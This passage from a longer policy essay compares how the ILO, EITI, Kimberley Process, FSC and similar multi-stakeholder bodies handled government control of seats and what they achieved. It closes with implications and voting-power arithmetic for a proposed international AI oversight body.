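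The Governing Body asked a committee under Arnold McNair, a former president of the International Court of Justice, to find out how far governments controlled employers' and workers' organisations in the ILO's member states. The committee's 1956 report documented control by the state or the ruling party in the Soviet bloc and elsewhere. But the committee could only establish facts, and the Soviet employer delegate that year, the director of a Moscow machine-tool factory, came back in 1957, 1958 and 1959.

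Employers and workers had more success keeping Soviet candidates out of their own seats on the Governing Body, where each group could exclude someone without a two-thirds vote or help from governments. Louis found that after 1954 members made every effort to prevent the election of a Soviet employer or worker. The first Russian employer joined the Governing Body only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

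The groups did not have to prove anything about an individual delegate or persuade a committee that their case was new. They also did not have to be fair, so an independent Russian employer might have waited just as long as an obedient one. Their resistance has weakened over time. In the 2017 elections, China's worker representative became a full voting member, although the Communist Party leads China's official union federation. The Chinese employer and both Russfian representatives remained non-voting deputies.

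### The United States leaves

The Conference's tolerance of government-controlled delegates helped drive the United States, the ILO's largest contributor, out of the organization. In 1970 the new Director-General, Wilfred Jenks, appointed a Soviet citizen as one of his assistants. George Meany, the president of the AFL-CIO, thought the Soviet Union was gaining too much influence. *The United States' Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization* (Beigbeder, 1979) records that Congress cut that year's U.S. contribution by half, or about $3.8 million, though the United States eventually paid the rest.

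The next quarrel was about the Middle East. In 1974 the Conference condemned Israel for racial discrimination and for violating union rights, without first asking any expert body to examine the allegations. A year later it admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) as an observer, and the American delegation walked out. In November 1975 Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, gave the two years' notice that the constitution required. His letter listed four concerns:

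- Governments were coming to dominate the workers' and employers' groups, which he called the erosion of tripartite representation.
- The Conference was selective about whose human rights violations it condemned.
- It condemned countries without following its own procedures for establishing the facts.
- It spent too much time on political disputes that belonged elsewhere in the United Nations.

Kissinger acknowledged that only a minority of countries had reasonably independent worker and employer groups. The United States had already sat alongside Soviet delegates for two decades, so the first concern alone would probably not have made it leave. *The United States and the ILO*, a briefing paper on the notice, describes the PLO's admission as the trigger for discontent that had been growing for years, especially in the AFL-CIO. Beigbeder also emphasises Meany's influence on President Jimmy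 Carter. The United States stayed in the World Health Organization and UNESCO, which had also become political, but American unions cared much less about those agencies.

The four concerns overlapped. A worker or employer delegate who took orders from a government could add a vote to the majorities that the US government disliked. The Algerian worker delegate, for instance, spoke strongly in favour of admitting the PLO. That does not prove that the Algerian government directed the delegate, since many independent unionists also supported the Palestinians.

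The United States hoped that its notice would lead to reform. Carter (1977), in *International Labor Organization Statement by the President*, quoted the letter as saying that the government neither wanted nor expected to leave. But in June 1977 the Conference failed to pass two measures that Western countries supported. One would have screened out political resolutions that had nothing to do with the ILO's work or bypassed its procedures. It received 134 votes in favour and two against, but 219 delegates abstained and the vote fell short of a quorum. The other was a committee report that listed violations of ILO standards by the Soviet Union, Chile and other countries. Nobody voted against it, but 197 delegates abstained and it also fell short of a quorum.

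The United States, which had provided a quarter of the ILO's budget, left on 6 November 1977. The ILO cut its planned spending for 1978 and 1979 by $42.3 million and reduced its programmes and staff, but it continued to adopt and supervise conventions. The United States rejoined in 1980 (Congressional Research Service, *The International Labor Organization (ILO)*, 2015). President Carter said that the ILO had returned to its original purposes, but delegates from communist countries still held their seats at the Conference.

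### The AFL-CIO loses its place

In June 2025 the United States, which had complained about government domination, faced the same accusation after the Trump administration left the AFL-CIO out of the American delegation to the Conference. The federation had usually represented American workers there for decades. A 1977 report by Congress's auditors, GAO's *Need for U.S. Objectives in the International Labor Organization*, described the federation as choosing the delegation jointly with the Commerce Department. Heritage Foundation's *International Labor Organization* notes that the AFL-CIO's president sits on the US president's committee on the ILO, as head of the most representative American workers' organisation in ILO matters.

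The US Department of Labor announced that its deputy secretary would lead a delegation "focused on promoting the Trump administration's America First labor agenda". The department may have meant only its own officials. If it meant the whole delegation, it was treating the worker's seat as part of the government's team.

On 11 June, in CTB's *Nota de solidariedade aos trabalhadores norte-americanos* (2025), six Brazilian union federations accused Washington of choosing union representatives for their political loyalty and urged the ILO to take concrete measures. David Joyce of the Irish Congress of Trade Unions asked his own government to speak out. ICTU's *2025 International Labour Conference* (2025) reports that Irish officials were very reluctant to do so in public, citing bad timing and American tariffs, and that others were reluctant too. Less than two weeks later, Ireland helped present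 a resolution on protecting civil society to the UN Human Rights Council.

The reluctance resembles that of 1938. Governments again had other business with a powerful member, this time over trade rather than the threat of war, and did not want to offend it over one delegate. Any proposal to exclude an American delegate would also have put more American funding for the ILO at risk. The United States is assessed for 22 per cent of the regular budget, and several member states had failed to pay what they owed. A draft resolution by the ILO Staff Union (2025) refers to a liquidity crisis and to the consequences of American funding decisions for staff.

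The omission did not give Washington control over the Conference. In June 2026, besides voting against the convention on platform work, the United States tried to change the ILO's language on gender equality and social dialogue. IndustriALL's *Workers' rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026) reports that these attempts failed. According to Joyce, the United States, Israel and Argentina also forced a vote on confirming Palestine's observer status and lost by a large majority. Neither union account mentions a new dispute about who spoke for American workers or any penalty for what happened in 2025. The ITUC put the United States on a "watch list" for workers' rights in 2026, but People's World's *International unions put U.S. on worker rights 'watch list'* notes that the warning has no legal force.

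### India and Belarus

Unions also complained about India in 2025. Umesh (2025), in *Multi Polarity Underpins the ILC Meeting*, reports that the Credentials Committee found that the Indian government had broken the rule on choosing delegates. It had denied a place to INTUC, a large union federation, and to a woman nominated as an adviser by another federation, CITU. The committee also criticised the government's handling of the case of a worker representative who took part in three Conferences in a row without the main federations' consent. The Conference adopted the report and advised India to follow the constitution.

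Umesh wrote in a communist party newspaper and openly sympathised with CITU, which had helped bring the complaint, so his account may favour CITU. Even by his account, the ILO found a violation but let the delegation stay. A year later, India's worker delegate disagreed with the government over the platform work convention, so a badly chosen delegation does not necessarily follow the government's position.

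Some complaints come from unions whose right to the seat is unclear. Malaysia's union congress also said in 2025 that its government had left it out, but a former secretary-general responded with a clarification (The Vibes, *MTUC claims it was excluded from ILC Conference, former sec-gen clarifies*, 2025). The three committee members in Geneva have a few days to decide, and they may find it hard to tell government interference from a dispute inside a union.

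Belarus raises the same problem as Italy did. A court there dissolved the independent union federation, the BKDP, in 2022, and its president, Aliaksandr Yarashuk, spent three and a half years in prison. In June 2026 he joined other trade unionists outside the UN's Geneva headquarters for the Conference's special sitting on Belarus. The legitimacy of the official Belarusian delegation came up in the Credentials Committee at the same Conference. If the committee accepted the old argument that no other organisation exists, the government would benefit from having dissolved the BKDP.

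### How often has the Conference excluded anyone?

The Conference excluded delegates at least twice before 1977, and probably slightly more often. In 1945 it refused Argentina's worker delegation. The Credentials Committee reasoned that a government cannot reach a real agreement with unions unless they are free to disagree. The same reasoning would have applied to Italy under Mussolini. The decision had little lasting effect. Argentina stayed away in 1946, and at the four Conferences after that, the committee rejected similar objections to Argentina's delegates for lack of evidence.

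The other exclusion was of South Africa's worker delegate, in 1963. Black workers' organisations had complained for decades, beginning with a protest in 1927 that the committee ignored. In 1959 the government consulted white unions no larger than SACTU, a multiracial federation it had left out. The committee agreed that race was a valid consideration but decided SACTU was still too small. Four years later one committee member proposed excluding the worker delegate, against the wishes of the other members, and the Conference agreed. By then many newly independent African states had joined the ILO and were determined to isolate the apartheid government. South Africa withdrew from the ILO before the next Conference.

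Objections failed much more often than they succeeded. At a single Conference around 1950, the committee considered objections to worker delegates or advisers from seven countries, including Greece, India and Venezuela, and upheld none of them. In 1959 it said that even if a government had not strictly followed the constitution, the circumstances might not justify asking the Conference to exclude the delegate. It used similar reasoning in 1969 for Greece, which was then under military rule.

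The few successes seem to have depended on how many governments already opposed the country. South Africa's unions had excluded black workers long before 1963, but the Conference did not act until African states had the votes to press the issue. The Soviet Union in 1938 and the United States in 2025 were too important for other governments to confront. Two exclusions are too few to prove a pattern, but a government deciding whether to pick its own worker delegate would have reason to think that having powerful allies mattered more than the rule.

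The committee's finding against India gave Indian unions an official criticism to use at home, and Japan changed its method of selection after repeated challenges. But the ILO has no penalty between advice and expulsion, and governments have usually preferred advice. A smaller, fixed penalty might have deterred more governments. Suspending one of the government's own votes, for example, would punish the government for breaking the rule instead of removing a worker's seat.

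### How the ILO survived

The ILO has outlasted all these disputes. Between 1935 and 1942 it lost Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, Romania and six Latin American countries. Windmuller calls it the only institution created at Versailles to survive the Second World War. Its membership grew from 61 countries in 1950 to 137 in 1978 and 187 today. It had adopted 149 conventions by 1978 and has adopted 44 more since.

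The ILO's leaders generally preferred a large membership to strict rules about delegates. Butler made that choice openly in the 1930s, and it probably persuaded some governments to stay. But the Soviet Union stopped attending just as the ILO was making concessions to keep it, and four decades later the United States left partly because the ILO had been so accommodating.

The ILO's structure may have protected it better than its leniency did. A government could gain a vote at the Conference by putting its own person in its country's worker or employer seat, but the international federations of unions and employers made it much harder to get that person onto the Governing Body. Those federations could keep bargaining with each other even when Kissinger thought that most countries lacked independent groups at home. The protection would be weaker if enough governments also placed allies inside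 the federations.

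## What have other bodies with shared seats achieved?

The ILO has nearly always let a country keep a delegate whom its government chose improperly. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which tries to make oil, gas and mining money harder to steal, was stricter with Azerbaijan, which then left. Campaign groups have walked out of a government-run scheme against conflict diamonds. Two other bodies, one for forests and one for technology companies, operate without governments, while one for private security firms gives governments a third of its board seats.

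### The EITI's national groups

A country that joins the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) publishes what extractive companies report paying its government and what the government reports receiving. If the companies report $500 million and the treasury reports $450 million, someone has to explain the gap. In each country, a group of government, company and civil society representatives oversees the work, approves an annual plan and publishes its minutes.

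EITI (2023) lets the three parties have different numbers of seats but requires each to appoint its own representatives. At the ILO, by contrast, the government formally nominates everyone. The EITI also requires organisations in the civil-society seats to be independent of government and companies "both operationally and in policy terms". A charity that won a fair election could therefore still fail this requirement if a ministry paid its rent and wrote its policy positions.

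EITI's *Protocol* on civil society sets five tests. Representatives must be able to:

- speak publicly about the process without fear of reprisal;
- operate freely, which includes registering their organisations and receiving money;
- communicate with one another and with groups that have no seat;
- take a full part in designing and monitoring the work;
- use the results to promote public debate about natural resources.

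The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *EITI Should Do Better to Protect Civic Space* notes that these tests cover everyone in civil society who is involved in the process, not only the people with seats. Otherwise a government could leave the seat-holders alone and arrest the colleagues who do their research. But the EITI's international board tries to establish a direct link to EITI work before it responds to a particular case, and a government can hide that link by charging a critic with tax evasion.

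EITI's international board has 20 members from countries, companies and civil society, plus a chair, and decides by consensus. Its responses range from a letter to expulsion. Under the current rules, set out in EITI (2025), the board must suspend a country that it rates "poor" or "very poor" on civil-society engagement. A "limited" rating brings a deadline for improvement. The ILO has no such intermediate penalties.

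### Azerbaijan's downgrade, suspension and exit

Azerbaijan was one of the EITI's early successes. It published the first national report in 2005 and in 2009 became the first country the board declared "compliant". In 2014 the authorities opened a criminal case against non-governmental organisations, jailed several of their leaders and drove others abroad. Publish What You Pay's *Azerbaijan Demoted* recounts that the board called the situation "unacceptable" that October and brought forward its next assessment. The president signed further restrictions in December.

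In April 2015 the EITI board downgraded Azerbaijan from "compliant" to "candidate" and gave it 12 months to make changes (EITI 2015). Azerbaijan was the first country to lose compliant status, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute.

For a second assessment in 2016, the EITI's secretariat interviewed people in Azerbaijan and rated progress on civil-society engagement as "meaningful". SDSG, an outside validator, reviewed the secretariat's work and lowered the rating to "inadequate" (*Validation of Azerbaijan*, 2016). Three members of the civil-society coalition were in exile for fear of arrest. At least 22 had faced special checks and questioning at the border over two years. New rules on registration and grants had stopped much independent work. SDSG had no time to interview anyone itself, so the two ratings reflect different judgements of the same evidence.

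The same validator praised Azerbaijan for reporting its oil revenues on time, while the government was making it harder for people to discuss those revenues.

EITI's *Board decision on the Validation of Azerbaijan* (2016) lists three rules that the government had to change between October 2016 and the board's next meeting. Civil-society organisations had to obtain new proof of registration every two years and register their grants with the Ministry of Justice. Foreign donors had to register each grant and obtain an official opinion on whether it was worthwhile. The board also told the civil-society members of the national group to show that they were independent, but gave them more time.

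By then people were disputing who held those seats. Turan, an Azerbaijani news agency, reported in *EITI Coalition Council Reports on Failure of Multilateral Group's Meeting* that both former and newly elected members received invitations to the national group's meeting on 2 February 2017, and that the new members walked out. Turan's *KZGO Concerned about Situation in NGO Coalition for EITI* describes a meeting of about 50 of the coalition's 160 members. The state oil fund called the meeting a platform for open dialogue, while a civil-society group saw it as an attempt to replace or neutralise the elected members. Turan's *EITI Board meeting has no consensus on Azerbaijan* adds that the government used friendly organisations to lobby for it inside the EITI. These accounts mostly give the independent groups' side, but they show that requiring members to be independent is much easier than agreeing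 on which members are.

The EITI board suspended Azerbaijan at its meeting in Bogotá on 8 and 9 March 2017. The government withdrew on 10 March, according to SOFAZ's *Azerbaijan's notice of withdrawal* (2017). Shahmar Movsumov, who led the government's delegation, called the suspension unfair in a statement reproduced in Turan's *Azerbaijan Announces Withdrawal from EITI*. He said that the government had completed every corrective action and that the EITI had drifted from its purpose of making revenues transparent. He promised that Azerbaijan would keep publishing its revenues. The EITI replied that Azerbaijan had made progress on the corrective actions but had not finished them.

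Movsumov's complaint about the EITI's purpose deserves some weight, because Azerbaijan did publish its figures. But publication is supposed to help people hold officials to account, and SDSG found little sign that it had. The reports had prompted little national debate about oil money and did not appear to have played a significant role in reforms.

The board upheld its rule but lost most of its influence over the government, and the organisations it was trying to protect lost their forum. The Azerbaijani coalition said the withdrawal went against civil society's will, according to Turan's *NGO Coalition Condemns Baku Decision to Leave EITI*. In December 2018 it was still asking the government to return. Sabit Baghirov, a coalition member, had predicted that lenders would impose tougher terms. Seven months after the withdrawal, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development approved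 a $500 million loan for a pipeline to carry Azerbaijani gas, so leaving did not cut the country off from international lenders.

### The Kimberley Process: a seat without a vote

The Kimberley Process began in 2003, after rebels in Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia had paid for wars with diamonds. Participating countries issue a certificate with each shipment of rough diamonds and refuse to trade with countries outside the scheme. A country that loses its place therefore loses most of its legal market. The Central African Republic regained full membership in 2024 after a decade-long ban, according to the Kimberley Process.

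Officials often call the Kimberley Process tripartite, as the EU's foreign service did in *Kimberley Process* (EEAS, 2025). But under the founding text, *Annex I Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), only governments are "participants", and they decide by consensus. They invite civil society and the diamond industry to attend as observers. If a country seems to be breaking the rules, others can send a review mission only if that country agrees to the mission, its size and its members. Observers are supposed to keep discussions about compliance strictly confidential, so a campaign group that joins to expose abuses accepts limits on what it can say about them.

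Global Witness, a campaign group that had exposed the trade in conflict diamonds in 1998 and helped to create the Kimberley Process, resigned as an observer of the scheme in 2011. That June it had joined other groups in walking out of a meeting in Kinshasa. The main dispute was over Zimbabwe, where the army had seized the Marange diamond fields in 2008 and killed about 200 miners. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as stones that finance rebels against legitimate governments, so the definition does not cover violence by a government's own army. Global Witness resigned when the scheme authorised exports from two companies at Marange. Its statement also criticised the scheme's failure to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and with years of rule-breaking by Venezuela.

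Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011) reports that Eli Izhakoff, president of the World Diamond Council, an industry association, conceded that the system was imperfect but replied that nobody can contribute to a process after leaving it. After leaving the scheme, Global Witness planned to keep working with the groups that stayed. Those groups could keep objecting from inside, but their presence also let the scheme keep citing civil-society participation.

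In November 2015 all 11 members of the civil-society coalition announced a boycott, just after governments accepted the United Arab Emirates as chair for 2016. The coalition accused Dubai of letting in diamonds from conflict areas. IMPACT's *Civil Society Boycotts Conflict Diamonds Certification Scheme* (2015) notes that diamonds left Dubai in 2014 at values averaging 40 per cent above those declared on arrival, a gap that could deprive African producers of revenue.

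The incoming chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem, called the boycott misguided and said the country had passed a review in 2015, according to Gulf News' *Boycott by the Civil Society group is misguided, says UAE representative*. During the boycott, he invited any civil-society organisation able to contribute independently to take part, according to The National's *Door still open for NGOs after boycott of Kimberley Process proceedings*. The invitation may have been sincere, but the founding text does not give civil society the right to choose its own observers, so a chair could also use such an invitation to find friendlier observers.

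The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition stayed united. In November 2016 it wrote that it would miss the annual meeting in Dubai, and complained that the chair, the UAE, had taken from January to October to answer its proposal for mediation (Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *Letter from the KP Civil Society Coalition* (2016)). Observers can embarrass the governments by staying away, but they cannot block decisions, and the UAE still completed its year as chair.

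The coalition later returned, and its members attended the 2025 meeting, which the UAE also chaired. Governments there tried and failed to widen the definition of conflict diamonds. African producers had proposed new wording that left out state armed forces. Jaff Bamenjo, the coalition's coordinator, said in IDEX Online's *Sunk* that the coalition and Western governments opposed the wording for that reason, while African countries, Russia and their allies refused to include state forces. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025) reported that the meeting also failed to choose a chair for 2026.

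The next attempt to agree on a new definition of conflict diamonds, in New Delhi, failed on 4 December 2026. The World Diamond Council had asked governments for an immediate decision, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. Both the industry and the campaigners wanted a broader definition, but neither had a vote, and any of the 60 participants could block a change. Governments did agree on administrative matters, including the secretariat's funding and future chairs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions* (2026).

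Even as it announced its boycott, the coalition credited the scheme with helping to reduce conflict diamonds, which some estimates had once put at a quarter of the market. It is unclear how much the scheme contributed, because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before it began, and peace alone would have removed many of those stones from the market. The definition of conflict diamonds also makes the result look better, because it excludes diamonds that pay for a government's violence.

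### Forests and technology companies: no government seats

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certifies wood and paper from forests that meet its standards. Environmental groups, companies and others founded it in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty. According to an older summary in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, its membership rules require each member organisation to have a governing board independent of government.

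FSC's members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes. As FSC explains, every chamber divides its votes equally between richer countries (the "North") and poorer ones (the "South"). Within each half, organisations have 90 per cent of the votes and individuals 10 per cent. Environmental organisations from the South therefore have 15 per cent of all votes, whether there are 20 of them or 200. Similarly, recruiting more timber companies does not increase the economic chamber's share. Each chamber also elects four of the 12 board members, according to FSC UK's *Global Governance & Staff*.

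Chamber voting has protected industry as well as campaigners. *Key changes blocked by industry at "make or break" FSC meeting*, a report by the investigative group Earthsight, accuses the wood industry of organising to veto the most important reforms. It also condemns an October 2022 decision to relax the FSC's rule against certifying companies that had replaced natural forest with plantations. Companies that did so between 1994 and 2020 can now seek certification if they make up for the damage. The FSC presents this as a way to get forests restored. Since a motion needs the agreement of all three chambers, industry could not have passed the change without support from environmental and social members.

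Greenpeace International gave up its membership of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 2018 because it thought the scheme no longer protected forests reliably. A body can lose an important campaign group even when no government is involved and civil society has a strong vote.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) deals with government demands for censorship and users' data. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Outside assessors periodically examine how each member company has handled such demands. The GNI's board, which includes all four groups, then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the shared principles.

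In the 2018–19 round, the board considered 11 companies and decided that all of them met the standard. Perhaps they did, since companies with worse records did not have to join. But members judge one another partly on confidential material, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the companies had good records or the test was lenient.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that later took part in the NTIA walkout, left the GNI in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. The foundation objected that secrecy orders from the US government, which had no seat at the GNI, prevented member companies from telling other members what the government had made them do.

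### Private security: governments as customers

In 2007 guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqis in a Baghdad square. Security companies later agreed on a code of conduct, and in 2013 they joined governments and civil-society groups in setting up the International Code of Conduct Association to oversee it. The United States, Britain and Switzerland were among the founding governments.

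Each of the three groups has four of the board's 12 seats, and a contested decision needs some support from every group. The association certifies companies, monitors them, hears complaints and can suspend or expel a member.

Expulsion matters because governments buy security. The US State Department made membership a condition of its main contract for protecting diplomats, and Swiss law requires companies that provide security abroad from Switzerland to sign the code. Neither the FSC nor the GNI can count on this kind of government support. But a government that depends on a company to guard its embassy may be reluctant to see the company expelled, so it has a conflict of interest when it judges a complaint. The association also has little power over companies whose customers do not ask for membership, such as Russia's Wagner Group, which never joined.

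### Did the EITI change how governments behave?

It is much easier to check whether a country published its oil revenues than whether publishing them reduced theft. *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (Sovacool, Walter and colleagues, 2016) examined the first 16 countries to comply with the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative. Using data from 1996 to 2014, it compared their governance and economic performance before and after joining, and against other countries. On most measures, the 16 did no better after joining than before, and they did not outperform the others.

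Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe (2017) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*. They found that corruption tended to worsen in mineral-rich countries, and that EITI membership offered some protection. Both results can be right, because a country whose corruption stays the same has not improved but may have done better than it would have outside the EITI.

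Selection effects complicate both studies because countries choose whether to join. Suppose a new president who wants to fight corruption joins the EITI and also dismisses several dishonest ministers. If corruption then falls, a simple comparison will overstate the EITI's effect because it includes the effect of the dismissals. Selection can also make the EITI look less effective than it is. David-Barrett and Okamura (2016), in *Norm Diffusion and Reputation*, found that countries received more aid as they progressed through the EITI's stages, which gives governments with poor records a reason to join without much intention of changing.

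Departures also distort the figures. After Azerbaijan left, the average treatment of civil society among the remaining members would have looked better even if no government had changed its behaviour. Researchers can adjust statistically for differences they can measure, such as income or oil production, but they can't easily measure a president's sincerity.

None of these studies isolates the effect of civil society's seats. All EITI countries must have a national group with three parties, so researchers can't compare members with and without one. The EITI's own evidence consists of examples. Its *Civil society engagement* reports that campaigners in Malawi used the national group to press for the publication of oil, gas and mining contracts, and that local groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo got theirs to investigate state-owned companies. These cases show that a seat can be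 useful, but the EITI has little reason to list seats that achieved nothing, because it is promoting its own rules.

### Did certification protect forests?

Researchers have better data on forests, because satellites can record clearing in both certified and uncertified areas. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) matched similar villages in Indonesian Borneo and estimated that FSC certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, and the incidence of air pollution by 31 per cent. Certification had no clear effect on fires, and it increased the area of small gaps inside the forest.

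In Mexico, by contrast, *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no evidence that certification reduced deforestation. The study followed individual forests over time, which removes the influence of permanent differences between them, such as steepness or distance from a city. One possible explanation is that the certified forests were already losing few trees, so certification could not have made much difference, however good the standards were.

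Wildlife may have benefited more than tree cover. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts et al., 2024) used about 1.3 million camera-trap photographs to compare seven certified and seven uncertified logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of the Congo. Mammals were encountered more often in the certified areas, especially large species such as forest elephants. Certified companies have to control poaching and close old logging roads, which may explain the difference. But the study covered only one period, so it cannot show whether the certified areas already had more elephants before certification.

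These results suggest that a body without government seats can change what some companies do. They don't show that the three chambers caused the change, since a standard written by a single expert might have had the same effect. The results also cover only companies willing to apply for certification, usually because their buyers wanted certified wood. This leaves out loggers who clear land for cattle, since they have no reason to apply.

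### MSI Integrity's review of 40 initiatives

The most sweeping criticism of these bodies is *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by MSI Integrity, an American non-profit that had studied them for a decade. The report examined 40 initiatives that set standards affecting human rights. To qualify, an initiative needed a governing body with several kinds of stakeholder, international standards, and some way to check whether members followed them. The report assessed the scope of the standards, the monitoring, the handling of complaints and any evidence of results.

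The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* reproduces an assessment of multi-stakeholder initiatives which concluded that "this grand experiment has failed". According to that assessment, the initiatives do not hold companies accountable, protect people from abuse or help victims obtain a remedy. It still found that they could be valuable for learning and building trust, and called for governments to regulate companies instead of relying on voluntary schemes.

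The review gives better evidence of how the initiatives work than of what would have happened without them. Reading an initiative's rules is enough to find out whether it has a usable complaints procedure, and if it has none, victims cannot get a remedy through it. But a review with no comparison group cannot show whether workers or villagers would have been worse off without the initiative. Companies and governments often create these bodies where the law is weak or badly enforced, so abuses among their members may partly reflect the places where they operate.

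*Rethinking MSIs*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, carried a reply against giving up on MSIs, headlined "Time to bury MSIs? Not so fast". The forest studies are also evidence against dismissing them all, although protecting trees or elephants differs from compensating people harmed by companies.

### Seats, votes and results compared

The Kimberley Process can close most of the legal diamond market to a country but gives civil society no vote. The FSC gives environmental and social groups two-thirds of the votes, but its certificate is valuable only if buyers want it. The security association comes closest to combining a civil-society vote with government backing, but there is less evidence about its results than about those of the other two.

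| Body | Who has seats | Voting rule | Strongest sanction | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITI | Governments, companies and civil society, in national groups and on the international board | Consensus on the board; national groups set their own procedures | Suspension or removal of a country | More published data; mixed findings on corruption and little improvement in wider governance |
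| Kimberley Process | Governments, with industry and civil society as observers | Consensus of governments | Exclusion from the legal trade in rough diamonds | Fewer conflict diamonds as defined, but the end of several wars also reduced them |
| FSC | Environmental, social and economic members; no governments | Three chambers with equal votes | Loss of certification or of the right to be associated with the FSC | Less deforestation in Indonesia, no detectable change in Mexico, and more large mammals in certified Central African forests |
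| GNI | Companies, civil society, academics and investors; no governments | Board decides on each company's assessment | Loss of membership | No controlled study of company conduct |
| International Code of Conduct Association | Governments, security companies and civil society | Contested decisions need support from all three groups | Expulsion, which can cost a company government contracts | No controlled study of harm by guards |

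## Does government control of a seat undermine the body's credibility?

Governments openly hold a third of the seats on the private security association's board, whereas the dispute in Azerbaijan was over seats meant for non-government members. A government can gain influence through either kind of seat, or without controlling any seat, and the damage to the body's credibility varies.

### Five kinds of control

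The plainest kind of government control is a government's own seat. A minister who votes for the national interest misleads nobody, and other members can discount the vote. Giving a government too much power can still reduce respect for the body. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, describe research by Tana Johnson, who found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say.

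A government can also choose the person who fills another party's seat. That alone doesn't show that the government controls the seat, since appointees sometimes act independently. India's worker delegate voted for the platform work convention while the Indian government abstained. The power to remove a delegate probably matters more. Someone whom a minister can replace at any time has less freedom than someone with a fixed four-year term, even if the same minister appointed both.

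Government control of the organisation behind a seat is harder to detect than control of the nomination. A state-run union can hold an election, choose its president as delegate and send the required papers to Geneva. A committee that checks only the nomination will find nothing wrong, because the government intervened earlier, when it decided who could run the union.

Money can give a government influence over the whole body. The United States withheld half of its ILO contribution in 1970 because it disliked one appointment to the secretariat. Debre and Koliev, in *Critical, co-opted, coerced?*, report that in September 2025 the Trump administration planned to cut major ILO funding and install one of its economic advisers, Nels Nordquist, as deputy director, although the plan was not fully confirmed when they wrote. The ILO constitution forbids governments to try to influence the staff,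 but it cannot make them pay. A member state that owes two full years' dues normally loses its vote. Because the rule covers the whole member state, the country's employers and workers apparently lose their votes too, though they had no say in whether the government paid.

Lastly, a government can stop the body from publishing its findings, even if it lets everyone else choose their own members and pays on time. Secrecy laws make this easy when the findings concern hacking or weapons. For an AI body this may be the most harmful of the five, because test results are most of what it would produce. If they are kept secret, a hospital could install a model without knowing that it had failed.

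### Who has to believe the body?

A frontier lab has to trust the body enough to hand over an unreleased model. Labs will worry about leaks, rivals on the board, and officials who might use a bad result against them in another dispute. A government role does not necessarily deter labs, since several of their leaders welcomed Hassabis's plan for a federally overseen body. The public has to believe the body when it approves a model. Rival states have to believe the body is not working for one of the others, or they will tell their labs to ignore it.

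The same appointment can reassure some groups and alarm others. For example, an American official on the board might convince the labs that the body's standards have force but lead Chinese officials to see those standards as a trap.

Many members of the public seem to want governments involved. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI rules. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authority to self-regulation by technology companies. Brazilians leaned slightly towards the companies, while Indians and South Africans showed no clear preference. The gap between government and company authority was small, about a quarter of the 12-percentage-point advantage for proposals that put safety ahead of innovation. The survey did not offer a body with shared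 seats, so its results cannot show whether people would prefer one to government or company authority.

### What a controlled seat does to the votes

The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter can change a result. For every combination of voters that would pass a motion, it counts each voter whose change of mind would make the motion fail. A voter's score is its share of all those cases. *Voting Power and Voting Blocs* (Leech and Leech, 2004) applies a closely related measure to an imaginary legislature of 100 members, some of whom vote in blocs.

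Suppose that each of the ILO's three groups votes as a bloc on a convention, which needs two-thirds of the votes to pass. Governments can pass it with the employers, the workers, or both. In all three cases, the governments could defeat it by changing sides. The employers could do so only if the workers already opposed it, and the workers only if the employers did. Governments therefore account for three of the five cases in which one group can defeat the convention by changing sides. This gives them 60 per cent of the voting power with half the votes, and the other groups 20 per cent each.

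If the governments also controlled the employers' group, they could pass any convention alone. The governments' score would rise to 100 per cent and the workers' would fall to zero, although the workers would still have 187 votes.

In practice, delegates vote less uniformly. Koenig-Archibugi's *Nongovernmental voters in international organizations* examined how individual delegates voted on 159 occasions at the ILO between 1966 and 2006. Workers were very cohesive, normally more so than the delegations of single countries, but employers were more often divided. Governments also disagree with one another, as they did over platform work. A minority of governments, each with one or two extra votes, is a more realistic danger than a united bloc of all 187. The table assumes that every state sends a full delegation and that all 748 delegates vote.

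| Votes each government controls | Governments needed to block a convention | Governments needed to pass one by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Its own two | 125 | Impossible |
| Three, including the employer's or the worker's | 84 | 167 |
| All four | 63 | 125 |

If governments control only their own seats, about two-thirds of them must vote together to block a convention without other delegates' votes. If each controls its whole delegation, about a third is enough. The Conference also needs a two-thirds vote to exclude a delegate, so 63 governments that control their whole delegations could block any attempt to exclude one another's delegates.

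In so large an assembly, a single controlled seat hardly affects the result, because it raises one government's share from two votes in 748 to three. On a small board, it can matter a great deal. If a board has four members each from governments, labs and civil society, and a decision needs eight of the 12 votes, the four government members can neither pass nor block anything on their own. If they control one more seat, they can block any decision, because the other seven members cannot reach eight votes. If they control a whole second group, they can also pass any decision.

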